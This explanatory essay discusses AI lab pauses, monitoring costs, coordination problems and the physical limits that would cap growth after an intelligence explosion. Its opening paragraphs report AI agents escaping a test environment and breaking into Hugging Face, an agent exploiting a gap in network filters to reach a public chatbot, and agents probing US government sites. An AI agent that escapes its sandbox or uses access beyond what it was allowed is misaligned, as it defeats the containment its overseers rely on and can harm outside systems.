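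OpenAI had stopped some of its work before the letter appeared. In July its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let some of this work resume under tighter controls. In August it decided that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. But OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports major gains in science and coding.

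The second pause began with a smaller failure on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The wider pause began around 25 September, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the pause ended on 1 October and that the company can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

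| Episode | Who decided | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | US government | 19 days | Access to two Anthropic models |
| August announcement | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Some reinforcement learning |
| September | OpenAI | About six days | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI down more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running it. If all its research needed monitoring, a fixed budget would support about 17 per cent less research, a loss of two months' work over a year, but only some of the research needs it. OpenAI may also have made up part of the time it lost in the pauses, because it kept its ideas and its chips.

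### Could a longer pause hold?

OpenAI ended both of these pauses itself, and neither lasted long enough for a rival to gain much. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), just before OpenAI announced the first pause in August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI has since said that pausing hurt its ability to compete.

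Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather race whatever the others did, so an agreement would need penalties. But some companies may prefer everyone slowing down to winning the race. They would need only a reliable way to check that the others had slowed down too. Many of the letter's signatories seem to see the problem this way, though it's easy to say so before an agreement exists.

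OpenAI has proposed shared rules that would require every company to show, at each of a series of capability thresholds, that its safeguards work before it goes further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not yet specify the thresholds or how to pass the first check.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed going further by law. Governments could block risky training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a shorter, voluntary version. A compulsory wait would set a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem rules out infinite growth in finite time, but growth could still be fast. Speed still rises 16-fold a year in the version of Solomonoff's example with a three-month floor,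 which is almost the same as a 90-day wait. Amodei's proposal would therefore give people some time to test each model, but it would prevent a very fast climb only if each generation brought a modest improvement.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable, since a large company can pay for assessments and wait 90 days more easily than a new one can. It is also Mokyr's mechanism, with AI companies as the established interest. But the danger could be real even if the rules would benefit established companies, and legislators could exempt companies far behind the frontier.

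Competition between countries is harder to deal with. In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, but Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China, as Condon reports. A long pause would need at least these two governments to want it, or one to stop the other by sabotage.

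An agreement to limit AI would also get harder to enforce over time. Suppose it forbids training runs that use more than a certain number of chips, but lets researchers keep improving algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but they could easily miss 400. If the agreement also slowed progress on algorithms to a tenth of that pace, getting down to 400 chips would take 50 years. But inspectors would then have to watch what researchers were working on as well as what they were building, and a government could use the same surveillance to suppress other research it disliked.

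## What would limit a civilisation after an intelligence explosion?

Even if no shortage of ideas, war or government prevented an intelligence explosion, and AI systems far more capable than any human spent years improving one another, they would still run into limits. Ord lists six, which could stop progress at very different levels.

| Ceiling | Why it stops the climb | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|
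| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and cannot foresee some chaotic events | Nothing |
| Resources | One star supplies only so much energy | Reaching other stars |
| Hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | Another kind of computer |
| Algorithms | The best possible neural network may also fall far short | Another kind of AI |
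| Training data | Records contain little about skills that people cannot put into words | New experience and experiments |
| The starting AI | The first system has weaknesses that halt the process early | Outside help, perhaps from people |

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could end well short of a mind that knows everything or reasons perfectly, though people who discuss such explosions often assume that this first ceiling is the only one that matters. Most of the lower ceilings might be temporary. For example, a plateau at the limits of silicon would last until someone built factories for silicon's replacement, which could take years even with superhuman engineers.

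Ord also describes a plausible sequence of phases. While people do the research, capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, each round of development gets shorter, so growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

Rapid progress could end abruptly by human standards. Suppose capability doubles every month in the machine-speed phase and then follows a logistic curve. When capability reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which would be hard to detect. About six months later, capability passes nine tenths of the ceiling.

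### A few per cent a year for 8,200 years

Even ordinary growth can't last very long. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy grows by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, which is less time than people have been farming. The economy would then be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a similar calculation by Hanson, in which the economy doubles every 15 years and so grows by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years.

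Faster growth reaches the limit sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years.

*More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, a follow-up by Karnofsky, answers readers who objected that creative people could keep making life better without using more matter. The objection is reasonable for the next century or so, since a phone now replaces a camera, a map and a shelf of records, but it is much harder to believe for a factor of 10^70. If that number measured how good life was, a one in 10^70 chance of living in the future economy would be worth more than the certainty of owning everything in ours. A finite amount of matter also has only a finite number of useful arrangements, so people would eventually run out of better ones.

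### Waste heat

The Earth would become too hot long before anyone ran out of atoms. Nearly all the energy that people use turns into heat, including energy from clean sources such as nuclear fusion. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put this waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is negligible beside the roughly 240 watts that the planet absorbs from the Sun. With Q for the waste heat in watts per square metre, their equation gives an average surface temperature, in kelvin, of

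T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

The table uses this equation to estimate how many years of growth in energy use, starting from today, would produce a given amount of warming.

| Warming | Waste heat compared with today | Growth of 1 per cent a year | Growth of 2 per cent a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C, perhaps enough for biodiversity to collapse | 500 times | 630 years | 315 years | 9 years |
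| 42°C, when the planet may start losing its water | 4,300 times | 840 years | 420 years | 12 years |
| 85°C, when the average surface reaches boiling point | 10,700 times | 930 years | 470 years | 13 years |

The equation ignores the time oceans take to warm, so the damage would come somewhat later than the last column implies. But a civilisation whose energy use doubled every year would reach this limit within a couple of decades, while one growing at today's pace would take centuries.

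Solar power helps, because panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat only by absorbing light that the Earth would have reflected, which on Balbi and Lingam's figures is at most about 30 per cent of the energy they collect. Moving industry into space would help more. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) treats the boiling point as a hard limit that efficiency cannot bypass. Efficiency cannot raise the limit on energy use on Earth, but it can let technology keep improving within that limit, since a chip that is a million times as efficient can do a million times as much computing for the same heat.

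### How much computing is possible?

Physics also limits how efficient computers can be. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a computer at this limit could do about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, three million times more than the roughly 10^13 of early 2025 chips. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might be even more efficient.

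Colder computers could also do more with the same energy. According to *Slysh haloes* (2026), erasing a bit takes one thirtieth as much energy at 10 kelvin as at room temperature. But a cold surface gives off heat slowly, so a cold computer would need a very large one. A shell that captured all the Sun's light and ran at 28 kelvin would have to be a hundred times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and a message would take more than a day to cross it. Such a civilisation could do an enormous amount of thinking in total, but any line of thought that involved the whole shell would be slow.

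The most extreme limits are hardly a practical concern. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" would perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second if it devoted all the energy in its mass to computing. In that state, it would resemble a nuclear explosion. Lloyd calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and there is no reason to think ingenuity would get anywhere near this figure.

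### Spreading to other stars

A civilisation that used all the Sun's energy as efficiently as possible could grow only by going elsewhere. Our galaxy has around 200 billion stars, but they are far apart and nothing travels faster than light. If the civilisation spreads in every direction at a constant speed, the volume it occupies after t years is proportional to t³, so its relative growth rate is 3/t.

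| Years since expansion began | Growth per year | Time until the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 260 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03 per cent | 2,600 years |

The speed of the ships doesn't affect these growth rates. With ships twice as fast, a civilisation would occupy eight times the volume at any date, but that volume would grow by the same percentage each year. Growth within our galaxy would eventually be even slower, because the galaxy is a fairly flat disc and territory on a disc grows only as the square of time. After ten thousand years, a civilisation that had once doubled its economy every month would be growing more slowly than medieval Europe did in its faster-growing centuries.

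Even cubic growth has to end, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and distant galaxies are gradually moving out of reach. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, estimate that this leaves a civilisation enough energy to ever process at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits in one place. They conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years, which is about how long it takes to get from one bit to that total by doubling every 18 months. Doubling every month would take 33 years, but in that time even light would reach only the nearest few hundred stars. Distance would therefore slow a fast-growing civilisation long before it used up the energy within reach.

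A mature civilisation might even choose to stop for a very long time and then resume on a far larger scale. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that it could save its energy until the universe is much colder and then do up to 10^30 times as much computing with it. But in 2019 Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that a civilisation could already dispose of the disorder that computers produce in other ways, so it would gain little by waiting.

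### Must cities keep innovating to survive?

The limits above would end growth gradually, but the model of city growth that Sandberg describes predicts crises that arrive faster and faster. The model comes from *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007), which compared cities of different sizes and found that many quantities vary with population raised to some power, β. For new patents in the United States, β was 1.27, so a city with twice as many people typically had 21 per cent more patents per person. β was 1.12 for total wages, but only 0.77 for petrol stations, because people in big cities share them more efficiently.

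They then assumed that a city uses its resources to support the people it has and to add new ones:

E dN/dt = Y₀N^β − RN

A city of N people produces Y₀N^β in resources. Maintaining one person for a year takes R of those resources, and adding one takes E. If β is below 1, maintenance eventually uses all the resources and the population levels off. If β is exactly 1, the population grows exponentially. If β is above 1 and the city starts out productive enough, its population becomes infinite in a finite time.

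When a real city runs short of something, Y₀ falls and upkeep overtakes production, unless an innovation gives the equation better values. New York, for example, was badly short of clean water until an aqueduct from the Croton River opened in 1842. The city then reaches its next crisis sooner because it has more people.

The time before a city's population would become infinite is proportional to N^(1−β), where N is its current population. Bettencourt and colleagues estimate this time at roughly 50 years for a city of a million. If β is 1.2, it falls to about 32 years for a city of 10 million and about 20 for one of 100 million. The innovations have to arrive somewhat sooner, because the city runs short of resources before then. As evidence, Bettencourt and colleagues show that New York's growth rate rose in several bursts, with brief slowdowns in between, and that the bursts got shorter.

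### Burnout or stability

In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, Wong and Bartlett (2022) extend this to whole civilisations. They suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single virtual city, which would follow the same equation. The gap between crises would keep shrinking until it was shorter than the time people need to innovate. Failing to innovate in time even once would then probably cause a collapse or a large setback, which they call burnout. Survivors might rebuild and go through the same cycle again, much as in Vinge's Wheel of Time.

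The alternative is what Wong and Bartlett call a homeostatic awakening, in which a civilisation notices where it is heading early enough to work out how to change course, and gives up unlimited growth for stability. Either way, it would never fill the galaxy, and they suggest this may be why we have seen no sign of aliens.

They think AI could make the problem worse, because β might rise above 2 if machines mostly interacted with one another. They calculate that below 2 the gaps between crises add up to an infinite time, so a civilisation that met every deadline could last forever. Above 2 the gaps add up to a finite time, so it would eventually fail whatever it did. But this threshold depends on the population rising by about the same amount in every cycle. If the population doubles in every cycle, the gaps add up to a finite time for any β above 1. For example, with a β of 1.2 and a first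 gap of 50 years, infinitely many crises fit into about 390 years. Ord's theorem implies that growth can't follow that path to the end if each innovation takes some minimum time.

A civilisation whose growth outruns innovation could collapse, but it could also just slow down to the pace that innovation allows, and the equation doesn't determine which would happen. A crash is more likely if the society uses up something it can't do without, such as groundwater, before it notices the shortage. If prices rise or people plan ahead, it is more likely to slow down.

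Wong and Bartlett's examples of partial awakenings include the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the cut in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the moratorium on whaling. These show that governments can sometimes agree to stop doing something dangerous, but none of them required anyone to give up growth. Wong and Bartlett say that there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis and that they published it to provoke discussion.

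### What the evidence about cities supports

Both theories compare different cities at one time to predict how a single city changes as it grows. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) argue in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* that this is generally a mistake. Suppose a town of 1 million people produces £20,000 per person, and a port of 8 million produces £26,000 per person because it has a good harbour. Comparing the two gives a β of about 1.13, but growing to 8 million would not make the town richer per person, because it would still have no harbour.

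Real data show the same kind of mismatch. In a sample of 19 cities, each city's built-up area grew roughly in proportion to its population, but comparing the cities with one another gave a β of between 0.5 and 0.7. For total wages in 363 American urban areas, the comparison between cities gave a β of about 1.13, while the average within individual cities from 1969 to 2015 was between 4 and 5. The second figure is so high because wages rose a lot across the whole country during those decades, even in cities whose populations hardly changed, so it isn't evidence of an even bigger explosion.

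Researchers also disagree about whether β is above 1. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) tried many ways of drawing city boundaries and found that most quantities rise in proportion to population. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) warns that, for some quantities, β can switch from above 1 to below 1 depending on the boundaries. That switch changes the growth equation's prediction from an explosion to a plateau. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that the statistical method can change the estimate too, and that a city's economy is unlikely to depend on its population alone.

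Even a reliable estimate of β slightly above 1 would not establish that growth would become infinite. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) shows that growth never becomes infinite if production per person instead rises with the logarithm of population, as in Kurzweil's internet example. Over the range of real city sizes, this logarithmic curve is hard to distinguish from a power law with β slightly above 1.

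New York is also an awkward example, because its population has hardly grown since 1950, from about 7.9 million to about 8.5 million, yet it became much richer without collapsing. Detroit lost more than half of its population over the same period, but mainly because it depended on one industry and its residents could move elsewhere. The evidence supports the claim that growing cities need new solutions to new problems. It gives little support to the claim that the deadlines for finding them must keep getting closer, and almost none to a prediction about civilisations run by machines.

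### When there is little left to invent

Progress could also stop because a civilisation had already developed almost all the technology it could. In 2013 Bostrom defined technological maturity as having capabilities that give a civilisation close to the highest economic productivity and control over nature that could feasibly be achieved. A mature civilisation might still prove new theorems forever, since there are infinitely many, and it might keep growing as it spread to other stars. But its machines would hardly change, even over a thousand years.

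Bostrom distinguishes this from a permanent halt below maturity, which he counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives in comfort, because the civilisation loses most of what it could have achieved. He has also conjectured that a civilisation will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible, as long as it does not effectively stop doing research.

A civilisation could find it hard to tell which of the two kinds of halt it had reached, because in both, researchers keep looking and find almost nothing. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought it probable that most of the underlying principles of physics had been firmly established, and two years later Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity. Superhuman researchers would understand their position better than Michelson did. They could compare their chips with the Landauer limit to see how much improvement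 was still possible. But nobody has a similar formula for the best possible algorithm, so a civilisation stuck at Ord's algorithmic ceiling might believe it had nothing left to discover.

### Ceilings far overhead

The limits may be extraordinarily high, which is the main objection to treating any of this as a case for stalled progress. In a note on physical limits that it calls rough, Forethought estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better software) could grow. Better software might multiply it by 10^12 and better chips by 10^6. Making more chips might multiply it by 10^5 using energy captured on Earth, and by another 10^9 using all the Sun's light. Together these come to 10^32. The software gain alone could turn a million AI researchers into a billion billion.

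A plateau set by physical limits would come only after a bigger transformation than any in history. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates a much smaller transformation by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific and the first moonwalk are then less than four years apart. Knowing that growth must eventually end would be little comfort to people living through even that. Physical limits are therefore a poor reason to expect a stall soon.

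But technologies differ in how much room they have to improve, and they would approach their limits at different speeds. In the table, the room for improvement comes from Forethought's note, and the doubling times are invented.

| Source of growth | Room for growth | Doublings | If each doubling takes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10^12 | 40 | 1 month | 3.3 years |
| Better chips, and more of them on Earth | 10^11 | 37 | 1 year | 37 years |
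| The rest of the Sun's energy | 10^9 | 30 | 3 years | 90 years |

If these stages happened one after another, capability would rise a trillionfold in about three years, then slow from twelve doublings a year to one. It would slow again 37 years later, and after another 90 years only other stars would be left to expand into. In practice the stages would overlap, so the slowdowns would be more gradual. Factories on Earth would also face the heat problem. Even with perfect solar panels, capturing as much energy as Forethought assumes would warm the planet by about 10°C according to Balbi and Lingam's equation, so industry might have to pause or move into space earlier.

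Slow experiments and scarce equipment would still limit how fast technology advanced. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it plausible that automated AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts, but questions whether enough such AI could then build radical new technologies within a couple of years. Software could therefore reach its limits while hospitals, power stations and houses had changed much less.

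Once machines do the research, progress no longer depends on an ever-growing human population. Past estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find would also matter much less, because an explosion on this scale could happen only if machines had kept overcoming that difficulty for a long time. Diminishing returns would matter again as progress neared each limit.

Deliberate restraint could stop technological progress at any level, and a sufficiently secure regime might prefer to stop well short of technological maturity. War could also interrupt progress, but reaching maturity would change the reasons for fighting. Rivals with equally mature technology would no longer need to fear that the other side was about to invent a decisive weapon, and they could gain much only by taking territory or energy from each other. If the survivors of a war that destroyed a tenth of everything could rebuild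 only as fast as the frontier expanded, with growth of 0.03 per cent a year, they would need about 350 years to recover. They could probably rebuild much faster, since they would already have the designs and their neighbours would have spare copies.
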